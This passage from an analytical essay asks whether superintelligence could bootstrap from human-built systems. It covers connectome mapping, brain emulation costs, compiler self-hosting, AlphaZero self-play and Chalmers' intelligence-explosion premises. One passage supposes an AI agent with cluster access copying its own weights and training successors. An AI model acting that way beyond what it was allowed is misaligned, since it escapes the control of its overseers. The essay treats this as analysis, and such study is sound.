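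The experiment tested a set of methods, so it provides little evidence about the limits of human intelligence. A small team designed the 6502 in a few years, and people understand it completely. According to Jonas and Kording, a correct guess about a system's overall structure would be reasonably easy to test, so the difficulty is coming up with the right guess. A more intelligent machine might be better at this. But it would gain little by running the same analyses faster, and the experiment provides no evidence that only a superhuman mind could find better ones.

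### Wiring maps

In 1979 Francis Crick, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, said neuroscientists should not bother to ask for things like the exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and a record of how all its neurons fire. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) quotes him and then describes a dataset that comes fairly close to that.

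To make a connectome, researchers preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then follows each neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes splits one neuron into several pieces or joins two into one, so people check and correct its work, a step called proofreading.

| Nervous system | Neurons | Synapses (connections) | State of the wiring map | Source |
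|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | about 300 | about 10,000 | complete | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| Adult fruit fly brain | 139,255 | 54.5 million | whole brain, after about 33 person-years of proofreading | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | over 200,000 cells, including some that are not neurons | about 500 million | traced by software, with only some neurons proofread | Bae and colleagues |
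| Human brain | about 86 billion | about 100 trillion | none | Schons; Kurzweil for synapses |

The worm's map appeared in 1986. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, estimates that it cost about $16,500 per neuron, or around $5 million for the whole animal.

The fly's map took much longer to become possible. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes how software traced the neurons, then academic teams and volunteers around the world corrected the result. The corrections took 33 person-years, or about half an hour per neuron if a person works 2,000 hours a year. When people rechecked 826 neurons, the existing tracings scored 99.2% for accuracy by volume. The map still has gaps. Software found about 130 million synapses, but fewer than half of their receiving ends are attached to a proofread neuron, mostly because people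 spent less time on the fine twigs where these ends sit. The map also leaves out electrical synapses, through which neurons pass current directly, because the images aren't sharp enough to identify them.

The fly brain offers some evidence on the argument between Allen and Kurzweil. Its 139,255 neurons fall into more than 8,400 types, about 17 neurons per type on average. Where the new map overlaps with an earlier map of another fly, the number of neurons of each type and the strong connections mostly agree. Kurzweil expected this repetition. But that is also a very large number of types for a fly, and Dorkenwald and colleagues report that the main neurons of a region used for learning smells vary a lot between individuals.

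For the mouse, Bae and colleagues recorded about 75,900 neurons in a living animal while it watched videos. They then cut the same piece of cortex into almost 28,000 slices, which took twelve days with people watching around the clock. Five automated microscopes photographed the slices over about six months, and neural networks traced the neurons in the images. People have proofread only some of the neurons, partly because mouse neurons are large and heavily branched. Schons says a mouse neuron can take forty hours or more to correct, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron.

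Narrow AI therefore already does much of the work of mapping neurons. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* credits deep learning with the initial tracing of the fly's brain, and researchers are now automating the corrections too. In the mouse data, *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* began with more than 10,000 pairs of neurons that seemed to share four or more synapses, and the program identified about 97% of these as tracing errors. Anyone who used the raw tracing to study such connections would mostly have been studying errors. A program needs to be good at recognising the shapes of neurons to find these errors, but it doesn't need general intelligence.

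### How far away a human map is

At forty hours per neuron, proofreading the 70 million neurons of one mouse brain would take people about 1.4 million working years. A human brain would take about 1.7 billion. At that rate, people clearly can't map a human brain unaided.

But people have software to help them. Google's PATHFINDER, a neural network that has learned what real neurons look like, reduces human proofreading by a factor of about 80, according to Schons. Proofreading a human brain would still take people more than 20 million working years, so the software has to become far better, though only at this one task. Schons reports that many experts expect to solve proofreading in the near future.

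Cost estimates have fallen quickly for the same reason. A 2023 report from the research charity Wellcome, cited by Schons, estimated that a mouse connectome would need $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for proofreading, and might take 17 years. Schons now sees a path to one in about five years for $100 million, though later in the same essay he puts the cost of the first one in the low hundreds of millions. Besides PATHFINDER, he relies on expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can show fine details, and protein "barcodes", which give neurons different colours so that software can tell them apart.

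Multiplying the mouse estimate by a thousand gives roughly $100 billion for the first human connectome at current equipment prices. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* budgets the same sum for a human map, and projects that the cost will approach $1 per neuron by 2030. That would be a steep fall from current costs, which Schons puts at about $100 per neuron for small animals and about $1,000 per neuron for proofreading alone in rodents. The estimates assume that automated proofreading will work as well on whole mammal brains as on the samples tested so far. They are best read as arguments that a human map is physically and financially conceivable, which few people would have said ten years ago.

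### From a map to a working brain

Lincoln Cannon argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) that scanning a brain could get around Allen's whole objection, because people can simulate a system they don't understand. He thought a sufficiently detailed scan could produce a thinking machine even if nobody knew why it worked.

The microprocessor supports his case. Jonas and Kording's analyses failed to explain the 6502, but the exact simulation they used came straight from the chip's wiring map. But this worked because engineers know exactly what a transistor does, and every transistor on the chip follows the same rule. Neurons in the human brain come in hundreds of types, behave partly at random and change with experience. A wiring map records which neurons connect, but not how strongly each connection acts, how quickly a neuron recovers after firing, or how learning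 will change the circuit. Researchers can estimate some of this from the images, as Dorkenwald and colleagues did in predicting which chemical each fly neuron releases, but most of it has to come from recordings of living brains.

Those recordings are scarce even for the worm. A map of its wiring has been available for four decades, but Schons says that the best recordings cover about half of its 300 or so neurons, for a few minutes, in worms held still. A freely moving worm twists into shapes that no tracking software can follow. No one has recorded every neuron in any adult animal. Because the recordings are so limited, the lack of a worm emulation, which sceptics often bring up, is not strong evidence that emulation is impossible. But it does mean that nobody has yet shown that a complete map plus good recordings will produce a faithful copy.

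Schons says a brain emulation would need at least the wiring, the activity of neurons, some other cells and influences such as hormones, and the changes that come with learning. No existing model has all of these. A model from the University of California, Berkeley, used a fly's full wiring and responded to simulated sugar with activity that roughly matched recordings from real flies. However, its builders silenced most of the virtual brain so that it wouldn't interfere with the feeding response, and the model cannot fly, court or learn.

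In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, but the result was very far from an emulation of one. They worked out the connections from an MRI scan much too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. Using 14,000 graphics processors, they simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120th of natural speed. Functional MRI, which Cannon had hoped would supply the missing information about how brains behave over time, can't show what any one cell is doing, because each point in the image covers a great many cells.

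Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, reviewed twenty years of this work and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide are working directly on brain emulation. The report's summary says the main barrier is the quantity and quality of experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* says the size of the connectomes researchers can map is growing faster than their ability to record activity across them. It recommends starting with animals with fewer than a million neurons, because researchers can already record from nearly the whole brain in some of them and find out which biological details matter.

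This does not contradict Jonas and Kording, who had all the data they could want and learned little from it, because the two conclusions concern different goals. An emulation needs data to set its parameters, and might then work without anyone understanding it. An explanation of how the brain learns needs a good theory, and may need much less data. Neuroscience may therefore be short of data for the first goal and ideas for the second.

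### What more intelligence would speed up

The third premise, that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the brain's organisation, depends on which of these shortages is the problem. A more intelligent machine would help most with analysis. It could correct tracings, suggest theories, design experiments to distinguish between them, and find explanations that researchers had missed in existing data. If the aim is to find the brain's learning algorithms, a good enough theorist might need few new measurements.

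Other obstacles are physical. Chemistry limits how fast tissue can absorb stains and swell, and microscopes have to photograph it slice by slice. More microscopes would shorten the imaging, but somebody has to build and run them. Schons therefore doubts that fast progress in AI will carry over to the whole process, which has dozens of steps that depend on earlier ones and can each fail.

Experiments on living brains are even harder to speed up. Implanted electrodes usually record up to about a thousand neurons and damage the tissue they pass through. Microscopes can record up to a million neurons, each about 20 times a second, but only in a region a few millimetres wide. Schons estimates that fully recording a human brain would require 17.2 trillion readings a second, nearly a million times as many as these microscopes can take. A superintelligence might invent better instruments, but it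 would still have to build them, test them on animals and get permission to open a healthy person's skull.

Intelligence could get around some of this by reducing the data needed. Schons expects researchers who work on large brains to rely increasingly on estimating activity from the structure and molecules of dead tissue. To learn how, they first need examples in which they know both the structure and the activity. Bae and colleagues' mouse data is one source. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a neural network that learned to predict how those neurons respond to videos and relates the predictions to the neurons' anatomy. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google have recorded about 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish and then scanned the same animal's brain, which took hundreds of attempts and more than $10 million. Schons calls the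 general approach speculative, and a machine couldn't obtain the examples needed to extend it to humans by reasoning alone.

So the third premise is most plausible for the brain's learning algorithms, which people also have the best chance of working out themselves. Even a superintelligence would have to wait for experiments before it could give a complete account of a human brain. It could probably finish sooner than people, who might never finish.

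### Emulation before or after superintelligence

Schons's optimistic estimate is that the first human brain emulation will arrive by the late 2040s, if researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons. He thinks that date could easily slip by 20 to 50 years. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would not reproduce a particular person or their memories.

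Forecasts for AGI are often much earlier. In a 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AGI was most likely to arrive around the end of the 2020s. If this is roughly right, and progress continues beyond the human level, superintelligence will probably come before a human brain emulation. A complete understanding of the brain would presumably come later still, since an emulation could run without it. A superintelligence might then speed up emulation by organising the work better, though the physical steps would still take time.

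A human brain emulation that worked as well as a typical person would be an AGI. If researchers built one using microscopes, animal experiments and programs like PATHFINDER, they would have built an AGI without using an earlier one, and the prior-AGI claim would be false. Schons's plan requires a lot of money and patience, but no step in it needs a machine with general intelligence.

One reason to pursue emulation now is that other approaches might fail. *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024) starts from Aschenbrenner's argument that AI developers have increased their computing power extremely fast, partly by spending much more on it, and can't continue once a single cluster costs between $100 billion and $1 trillion. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, Koene argues, further progress will depend on new ideas, which may have to come from the brain. He prefers emulation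 to ordinary neuroscience because he thinks the important lesson may be how several of the brain's algorithms work together. He also cites Jonas and Kording as a reason to trace real circuits from beginning to end instead of relying on correlations.

Emulating small brains would be fairly cheap insurance against a stall in AI progress. Schons thinks that about $100 million, a thousandth of the cost of a $100 billion computing cluster, could fund a serious attempt to emulate brains of fewer than a million neurons, with a first accurate model in three to eight years. But a fly or a young fish may not have the combination of algorithms that Koene hopes to find, and a human emulation would come too late to help if the stall lasted only a few years. As with the argument from data efficiency, the ideas that AI is missing would not have to come from brains.

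Another reason people give is safety. Schons first became interested in emulation because he hoped that AI models built from human brains would share human values. He is less sure of this now, given how quickly AI is developing. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that an emulated person would be an aligned or mostly aligned AGI "in a sense", because its goals would be largely human. It argues that research towards emulation would probably still do more harm than good. Koene wants that research to produce ideas that help people build AGI, which is a reason not to fund it for anyone who thinks AGI is already arriving too quickly.

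## Where the first system in the chain would come from

The first AGI cannot have been built with the help of an earlier one, so the claim that building AGI requires an earlier AGI fails unless its defenders weaken it. A chain of AI systems leading to superintelligence avoids this problem, because people could build the first system. But some critics deny that a maker can produce anything more capable than itself, and others think a machine cannot improve on a design it doesn't understand.

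### The regress

Three statements cannot all be true:

1. Every AGI needs help from an AGI that existed before it.
2. There was a time when no AGI existed.
3. Somebody will build an AGI after that time.

Each step back from an AGI to the one that helped build it covers at least the time it takes to build a machine, so a finite number of steps reaches the time when no AGI existed. The earliest AGI in the chain therefore had no helper, which contradicts statement 1. Statement 2 is a matter of record, so anyone who accepts statement 1 has to reject statement 3.

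People are generally intelligent and could act as the first helpers, but the prior-AGI claim assumes that people are not enough.

The claim that building AGI requires an earlier AGI could be limited to brain-like AGI, a machine that uses the brain's own methods. Engineers could first build an AGI that works quite differently, and that AGI could then work out how the brain works. This order fits the forecasts in which superintelligence arrives before a human brain emulation. However, the claim would then no longer apply to AGI in general.

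The other way to avoid a regress is for the helper to fall short of AGI. For example, if machines are scored from 0 to 100, with AGI at 100, people might be able to build a machine that scores 40 without help. If each machine then helps them build one that scores 20 points higher, they reach 60, then 80, then 100. Every machine above 40 needed an earlier one, but the machine that helped build the AGI scored only 80. Real capability doesn't fit on one scale, and the steps may not stay this large, but the example shows that dependence on earlier machines needn't lead to a regress.

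### A compiler that compiles itself

Programmers solved a similar problem long ago. A compiler is a program that translates human-readable source code into instructions a processor can carry out. People often write a compiler in the same language it translates, so they need an existing compiler before they can run the new one. GCC, a widely used free compiler, is an example. According to its installation guide, parts of it "can only be built with GCC".

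Programmers can solve this problem by writing the first version of the compiler in machine instructions, or in a different language that already has a compiler. Once that version works, it can compile its successors.

The *Makefile Targets* page of GCC's manual describes the modern procedure. First, whatever compiler the computer already has turns GCC's source code into a working copy of GCC. That copy compiles the same source code again, and the result compiles it a third time. The last two copies should be identical, because GCC should translate a program the same way whichever compiler produced it. If they differ, GCC has probably compiled itself incorrectly.

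Later versions can depend on earlier ones even though the first did not. If every AI laboratory someday relies on AI to build its next model, that won't show that the first model needed AI to build it.

The compiler analogy is much less useful for showing that a chain would produce more capable systems. The third copy of GCC is the same as the second, so compiling it a fourth time would gain nothing. A self-compiled compiler can be faster, but it does the same job as before. In tests with an old version, GCC 3.3, programmers recorded how the compiler ran and used the record to optimise it, and it then compiled C programs about 7% faster. Its new abilities come from people who edit the source code.

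A mailing-list message, *Re: Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI*, explains why self-improving programs tend to run out of gains like this. A program has a limited set of rules of thumb for improving things, and they can find only a limited set of improvements. Applying them to the program itself may help it find the same kinds of improvement faster, but not new kinds. According to a summary of his essay *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky expected in 2008 that if someone applied a process for improving other processes to itself, it would either take off or, like a compiler, stall immediately.

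Another difference is that programmers know exactly what a correct compiler should do before they write one, while nobody has an equivalent specification for AGI.

### Whether a maker can surpass itself

The chain can start only if people can help produce something more capable than themselves, and it can continue only if each system can do the same. The claim that makers can't do this is false as a general rule, since people build cranes that lift far more than they can. Anyone who defends the claim for AI must think intelligence differs in this respect from abilities like lifting.

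In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby (1956) answers the argument that a machine can do no more than its designer because it can select only what he made it select. Ashby compares this to the reasoning of a medieval engineer who knows that no lever or pulley puts out more work than a man puts in, and who concludes that no machine can amplify a man's power. Yet a stoker who shovels coal into a furnace can keep a whole factory running, because the little energy he supplies releases the much larger amount stored in the coal.

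Ashby thinks selection can work the same way. Suppose someone who needs a plumber knows of two and chooses one, a selection of one bit ($\log_2 2 = 1$). That choice leads a secretary to find the plumber's number among the 50,000 in the directory, a much larger selection of $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits.

Ashby had also built a machine on this principle, the Homeostat, with four linked units and four needles meant to stay near the centre. If they didn't, the machine changed its internal connections at random until it found an arrangement that kept them there. He supplied about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers, without working out in advance which ones would succeed.

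This answers the argument that a designer must already have the solution. The designer does still need a way to recognise a solution, and that can take a lot of work. Ashby calculates that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read as a code, spell out a particular short equation over 100,000 times a second. But the equation takes 73 binary digits to write, so each correct copy has to be picked out from about $2^{73}$, or $10^{22}$, other sequences.

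#### Lovelace's objection and Turing's child machine

Ada Lovelace gave a famous version of the principle in 1842, when she wrote about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. She held that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) quoted her and replied that she had no reason, on the evidence available to her, to credit machines with originality, but that this didn't prove they could never have it.

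Turing wrote that machines often surprised him because people don't immediately see everything that follows from what they know. He had written a small program that turned one sixteen-figure number into another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the next one. But surprise is not a very strong answer to Lovelace's objection, because a random number generator is also surprising and isn't more capable than the person who built it.

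Turing's better answer was to build a machine that learns. He estimated that it would take about sixty programmers fifty years to write a program that could imitate an adult in conversation, even if they never threw any work away. He suggested instead writing a program like a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", which would make the program fairly easy to write.

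Nobody would get the child machine right the first time. An experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, then change it and try again. Turing compared this process with evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to the structure correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to fix it.

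An educated machine would then get much of its ability from its teachers and its experience, so its maker doesn't need to have the same abilities. The editor's introduction to Ashby's paper attributes a similar idea to him, that a machine's true designer is the combination of its builder and the environment that sends it information.

Turing had little evidence that this would work. He had taught a simple child machine a few things, but by methods so unorthodox that he didn't count the experiment as a real success. Today's neural networks are much stronger evidence. Engineers write a fairly short program, and the network gains most of its abilities through training. Turing also predicted that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, which has proved true of neural networks.

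#### Von Neumann's threshold

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could make another as complicated as itself. Machine tools usually make things simpler than themselves, but living things have produced more complicated descendants. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes his conjecture that machines below a critical size make only machines less complex than themselves, while those above it can make machines that are equally complex or more so.

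Von Neumann described a machine that reaches this threshold. It floats among spare parts and has a tape that holds a coded description of the machine. A controller first has a copier duplicate the tape, then has a constructor read one copy and assemble the machine it describes. Finally, the controller attaches the other copy to the new machine, which can now do the same. Because the copier doesn't interpret the tape, the description doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would lead to an infinite regress.

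Random changes to the tape can produce offspring with new abilities. If a change affects the copier, constructor or controller, the offspring probably cannot reproduce. But a machine can carry an extra part that has nothing to do with reproduction, and its descendants inherit any changes to that part. Repeated selection among these descendants could produce machines more capable than the original.

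This refutes the idea that a product must always be simpler than its maker. But von Neumann had no precise measure of what he called "complication", and described it loosely as the potential to do things. The ability to reproduce is also not a sign of intelligence, since bacteria have it. His threshold therefore gives no way to tell whether a given AI system could start a chain.

Evolution is the best counterexample to the principle, since it produced human intelligence without having any. It needed only variation, inheritance and selection. So general intelligence doesn't always require an intelligent maker, let alone an earlier AGI. However, evolution took billions of years and an enormous number of organisms. We also wouldn't be here if it had failed, so our existence shows that evolution can produce intelligence, but not how likely it was to do so. Thompson's evolved circuit suggests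 that engineers can get useful results from a similar process much faster, at least on a small task.

### AlphaZero

Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) suggested that a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer". Chess programs did so decades ago, but most of them judged positions by rules that people had written. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without human games or advice on strategy. Its designers gave it the rules of each game, a search procedure and a neural network with random settings, so it began by playing badly.

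The network takes a position as input and outputs a probability $p_a$ for each legal move $a$ and a number $v$ between $-1$ and $1$. The probabilities are a guess about which moves are worth considering, and $v$ predicts the result, where $-1$ is a loss and $1$ is a win.

Before each move, the program searches ahead, using the network's guesses to decide which lines of play to explore and the network's predictions to judge the positions it reaches. It spends more time on moves that turn out well. For example, the network might give a bishop move a probability of 10%, but the search might keep finding that it leads to good positions and end up spending 60% of its effort there. That 60% is a better guide to the move than the original 10%. The symbol $\pi_a$ denotes these improved proportions.

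AlphaZero plays against itself in this way until the game ends with a result $z$, which is $1$ for a win, $0$ for a draw and $-1$ for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a,$$

along with a small penalty that discourages extreme settings. The first term is large if the network predicted the wrong result. The second is large if its guesses about moves differ from what the search found. So the network learns to guess immediately what previously took a search to discover. A search that starts from the better network finds better moves still, and the cycle repeats.

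DeepMind reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors. In a later thousand-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Its designers had built a system that far surpassed them in one domain.

AlphaZero is a small bootstrapping chain, in which each version of the network helps produce the data that trains the next. It also shows how weak the first system can be, since the first network had no training in chess. But AlphaZero improved only at playing, not at designing chess programs. People wrote its search and training procedures, which stayed the same throughout.

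It also had unusually good feedback. The rules of chess determine exactly what follows from each move, so the program could play millions of games inside a computer. They also determine who has won, so nobody had to judge its play. Because it played itself, its opponent was always about as strong as it was.

No comparable score exists for general intelligence. A useful one would have to cover everything from settling a lease dispute to planning an experiment, and people disagree about what counts as doing many of these tasks well. Some results take years to arrive, and no simulator reproduces the everyday world as exactly as a program can reproduce a chessboard. Developers can use something closer to AlphaZero's method where a computer can check answers, as it can for formal proofs and some code. But even tests of code can reject correct work, as flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified did.

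Language models do badly when they have to supply this feedback themselves. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which a model that repeatedly criticised and revised its own answers stopped improving after a few rounds, and others in which models without outside feedback often made their reasoning worse by revising it. Training successive models on unfiltered output from earlier ones can also cause "model collapse", in which the output becomes less and less varied. These results don't rule out a chain, because developers can filter what a model produces or check it against the world. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), lists training on self-generated data among the ways AI systems already take part in their own improvement. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that models which reason at length before answering already help produce better training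 data for their successors. This would resemble AlphaZero's use of search, provided there is a way to tell good answers from bad ones.

### Seed AI and understanding one's own design

A seed AI, a term that comes from Yudkowsky, is a starting system that people build and that can then improve its own ability to make improvements. AlphaZero doesn't qualify, because it never improved its own learning procedure. A seed AI doesn't have to be an AGI, since a system might be good at AI research and poor at much else.

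The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set a stricter condition in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011). They name one absolute prerequisite for runaway improvement, which is that an AGI "must become smart enough to understand its own design". They argue that a proper AGI would meet this condition because it would have every intellectual ability that people have, and some people would understand how it worked.

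They use "AGI" to mean a machine that can compete with the best human minds. If the term only required the abilities of a typical person, it might cover a machine that could run a household but would be useless in an AI laboratory. They date the explosion from the day their AGI starts work in such a laboratory. They deliberately leave aside how people would build it, so their argument begins after the first system exists.

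Peter Bishop, a futurist whose reply appears with the 2012 version of Loosemore and Goertzel's essay, disputed the condition. He pointed out that people don't understand their own design, yet the essay assumes they will build an AGI. If the AGI were a neural network, its makers might not understand how it worked, and the AGI might not either.

The disagreement depends on what "design" means. The engineers who build a neural network know its architecture, training procedure and training data, but not what most of its billions of learned numbers, called weights, contribute to its behaviour. Bishop's claim that it is "literally impossible" to understand why a network makes its judgements is too strong. Zhang and colleagues describe work in which researchers found features inside a language model that distinguish things it has information about from things it doesn't. When the researchers altered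 these features, the model made things up more or less often. This is still very far from understanding a whole network.

Loosemore and Goertzel's condition is reasonable if "design" means the architecture and training procedure. To improve AI research, a system needs to understand how people build AI, which it could learn from the papers and code that engineers use. The condition is too strict if "design" also includes what all the weights do, because today's engineers don't know that and still build better networks. They change the training procedure, train a new network and test it, much as Turing proposed to do with child machines. An AI system could do the same without understanding its own weights, as long as it could judge the results.

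### The proposed introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that an AI system can keep improving itself without human help only if it can simulate its own workings and use the result to choose changes. They call this the introspection threshold, by analogy with von Neumann's threshold.

Their starting point is a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. Let $\varphi_e$ be what a program with source code $e$ computes. For any computable procedure $f$ that turns one program's code into another's, there is a program $e$ such that

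$$\varphi_e \simeq \varphi_{f(e)},$$

which means that $e$ and $f(e)$ give the same output for every input. A practical consequence is that a programmer can write a program that obtains its own complete source code and works with it. The simplest case is a quine, a program that prints its own code. A reply in the forum thread *Ask LW* used quines against the claim that no physical system can fully understand itself, and asked how understanding something differs from being able to specify it completely. The difference seems important here, because a quine can reproduce every character of itself but can't improve any of them.

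Zhang and colleagues therefore add parts that let the program run a simulated copy of itself for a limited number of steps, score how the copy did, and use the score to produce altered code. They prove that a finite, self-contained program that can direct changes to every part of itself must include a description of its whole body and an interpreter for that description. They don't claim to have proved that such a program would improve, which depends on how well it scores and chooses changes.

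They think current language models fall short because a model's weights take up far more space than the text it can process at once, and there is no established evidence that models in use can inspect and control their own weights. The weights are also approximate numbers, so small errors in a model's picture of itself could build up over repeated changes.

These are obstacles for a model that has to rewrite itself from the inside, but they matter much less for a chain, because a system can build a successor without rewriting itself. An AI agent with access to a computing cluster could copy a file of weights without interpreting it, just as von Neumann's copier duplicates the tape. It could then start a training program that adjusts the copy, and test the new model by running it instead of simulating it internally. People already train and test networks this way without being able to interpret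 them.

Zhang and colleagues could fairly answer that such an agent isn't self-contained, because it relies on training software and tests that people wrote. They accept that systems below their threshold may improve with such outside help. But the bootstrapping claim allows the first system to have that help. People can supply the computers, software and tests, and later systems may take over more of that work. The first system does need a method of building AI that people or machines can keep improving, which the philosopher David Chalmers calls an extendible method.

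## From human level to superintelligence, premise by premise

In 1965 I. J. Good gave what is still the basic argument that one very capable machine would lead to far more capable ones. He described an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses people at intellectual activities, including designing machines, and so could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

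But a machine could be a better designer than people and still be unable to design anything more intelligent than itself. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues that this can't be true of the first such machine if people designed it. That machine is no more intelligent than the best machine people can design. Because it is a better designer than they are, it can design something more intelligent than their best, and therefore more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, as long as the successor's extra intelligence also makes it a better designer.

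Chalmers then divides the argument into three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. If there is AI of that kind, there will soon be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. By "soon" he means within decades, but he allows centuries for the first premise. His timeline is much more cautious than that of Good, who expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

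Chalmers also points out that the chain needn't start at the human level. It could start with a much less capable system if that system could design a better one, though he isn't sure that any system below the human level could.

### Extending the method

Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that people will build AGI with an extendible method, one they can keep improving. If they do, the premise follows almost automatically, so the argument depends on whether the method will be extendible. Human reproduction is an example of a method that isn't. It regularly produces general intelligence, but nobody can have more intelligent children just by getting better at reproducing.

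Brain emulation may not be an extendible method. Once an emulation behaves like the original, copying the brain more accurately only reproduces the same mind more faithfully. People could run it on faster hardware, but Chalmers doesn't count speed as intelligence. To make it more intelligent they would have to change it, and since an emulation can work without anyone understanding it, they might not know what to change. They could experiment more easily than on a living brain, though, because they could alter one feature, see what happened and restore the original. Chalmers therefore expects emulation to help people find an extendible method, even if emulation isn't one itself. An emulated researcher could also help with the search, since running a hundred times faster than a person would let it do a century of thinking in a year.

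Developers first train today's language models to imitate human writing by predicting the next piece of a text. They have scaled up this method with larger networks and more text, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the networks have grown faster than the supply of new text, and some researchers expect suitable text to run out this decade. Even with enough text, a perfect predictor would continue a mediocre essay with more mediocre writing, because it is trained to match what people write.

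A system trained to predict human text can learn more than any one person knows, since it learns from physicists and lawyers alike. Predicting text can also be harder than writing it. If a page gives a very large number followed by its two prime factors, the author probably started with the factors and multiplied them, but a system predicting the page has to factor the number. Imitation can therefore take a system past individual people in some respects, but it doesn't directly reward ideas better than those in the text.

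Training by trial and error can reward such ideas, because it reinforces whatever scores well. AlphaZero surpassed human players this way. Chalmers expected both machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible, because people could improve the procedure or run it longer. This seems right wherever a good score exists. Developers now start with imitation and add trial and error on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. They can probably extend the current approach at least on those tasks, but no comparable score exists for general ability.

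Chalmers finds two possible objections unlikely: that people are already near the upper limit of intelligence, and that our ability to create intelligence stops exactly at our own level. It would be surprising if evolution had only recently happened to reach the upper limit.

### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues discuss a more specific reason why imitation might stop near the human level, the "abstraction barrier". Alexander Lerchner, one of the group, proposed this hypothesis, which holds that a system trained mainly on human writing can recombine human concepts but cannot form fundamentally new ones. He argues that computation alone can't produce such concepts, and that only an agent with experience of the physical world can connect symbols to it.

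Genewein and colleagues offer a thought experiment. Suppose developers trained a modern model on as much text as they use today, but the text contained only scientific knowledge from before Newton. It would not cover calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity.

That is probably true, but no person of the time could have done it either. People needed more than two centuries of observations and experiments to get from Newton to Einstein. Demis Hassabis has proposed a fairer test of whether an AI given only the information Einstein had could come up with general relativity. In 2025 he said it clearly could not. AI systems have since produced new proofs in mathematics, but Genewein and colleagues count theorem proving as exploration within concepts that people supplied. They suggest that a superintelligence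 may have to create new concepts.

The barrier, if it exists, might not end the chain. Large groups of AGIs might still outperform human institutions, even if no single system qualitatively surpassed people. Systems might also form new concepts by learning from experiments, but they would then have to wait for chemical reactions, growing organisms and other physical processes, which might limit progress to the pace of experimental science.

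The evidence for the barrier is weak so far. Nobody has run the thought experiment, and Lerchner's claim about experience is philosophical, so test scores can't settle it. The hypothesis is also weaker for systems that learn by trial and error, as AlphaZero did without any human games.

### What "10% more intelligent" means

The third premise, which leads from above-human AI to superintelligence, rests on the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis.

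Suppose people score 100 on some measure of intelligence, and the best machine they can design scores 110. If the thesis is true, that machine is at least 10% better at designing AI than they are. It can therefore design one that scores 121, which can design one that scores 133, and so on. The 49th machine would score more than 100 times as much as a person.

Suppose instead that the machine with a score of 110 is only 5% better at designing AI. Its best successor scores 115.5. If the improvement in design ability halves again, to 2.5%, the next machine scores about 118.4. Each machine is more intelligent than the one that designed it, but if the gains keep halving, no machine will reach 122. Good's conclusion that each machine could design a better one is therefore not enough to lead to superintelligence. The improvements also have to stay large for long enough. Chalmers notes that the thesis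 need only hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence, and only for one type of system.

But it isn't clear what these scores measure. An IQ of 110 does not mean someone is 10% more intelligent than average, because IQ only shows where a person stands relative to other people. Loosemore and Goertzel, who expect an intelligence explosion, concede that no precise and objective measure of general intelligence extends far beyond the human range.

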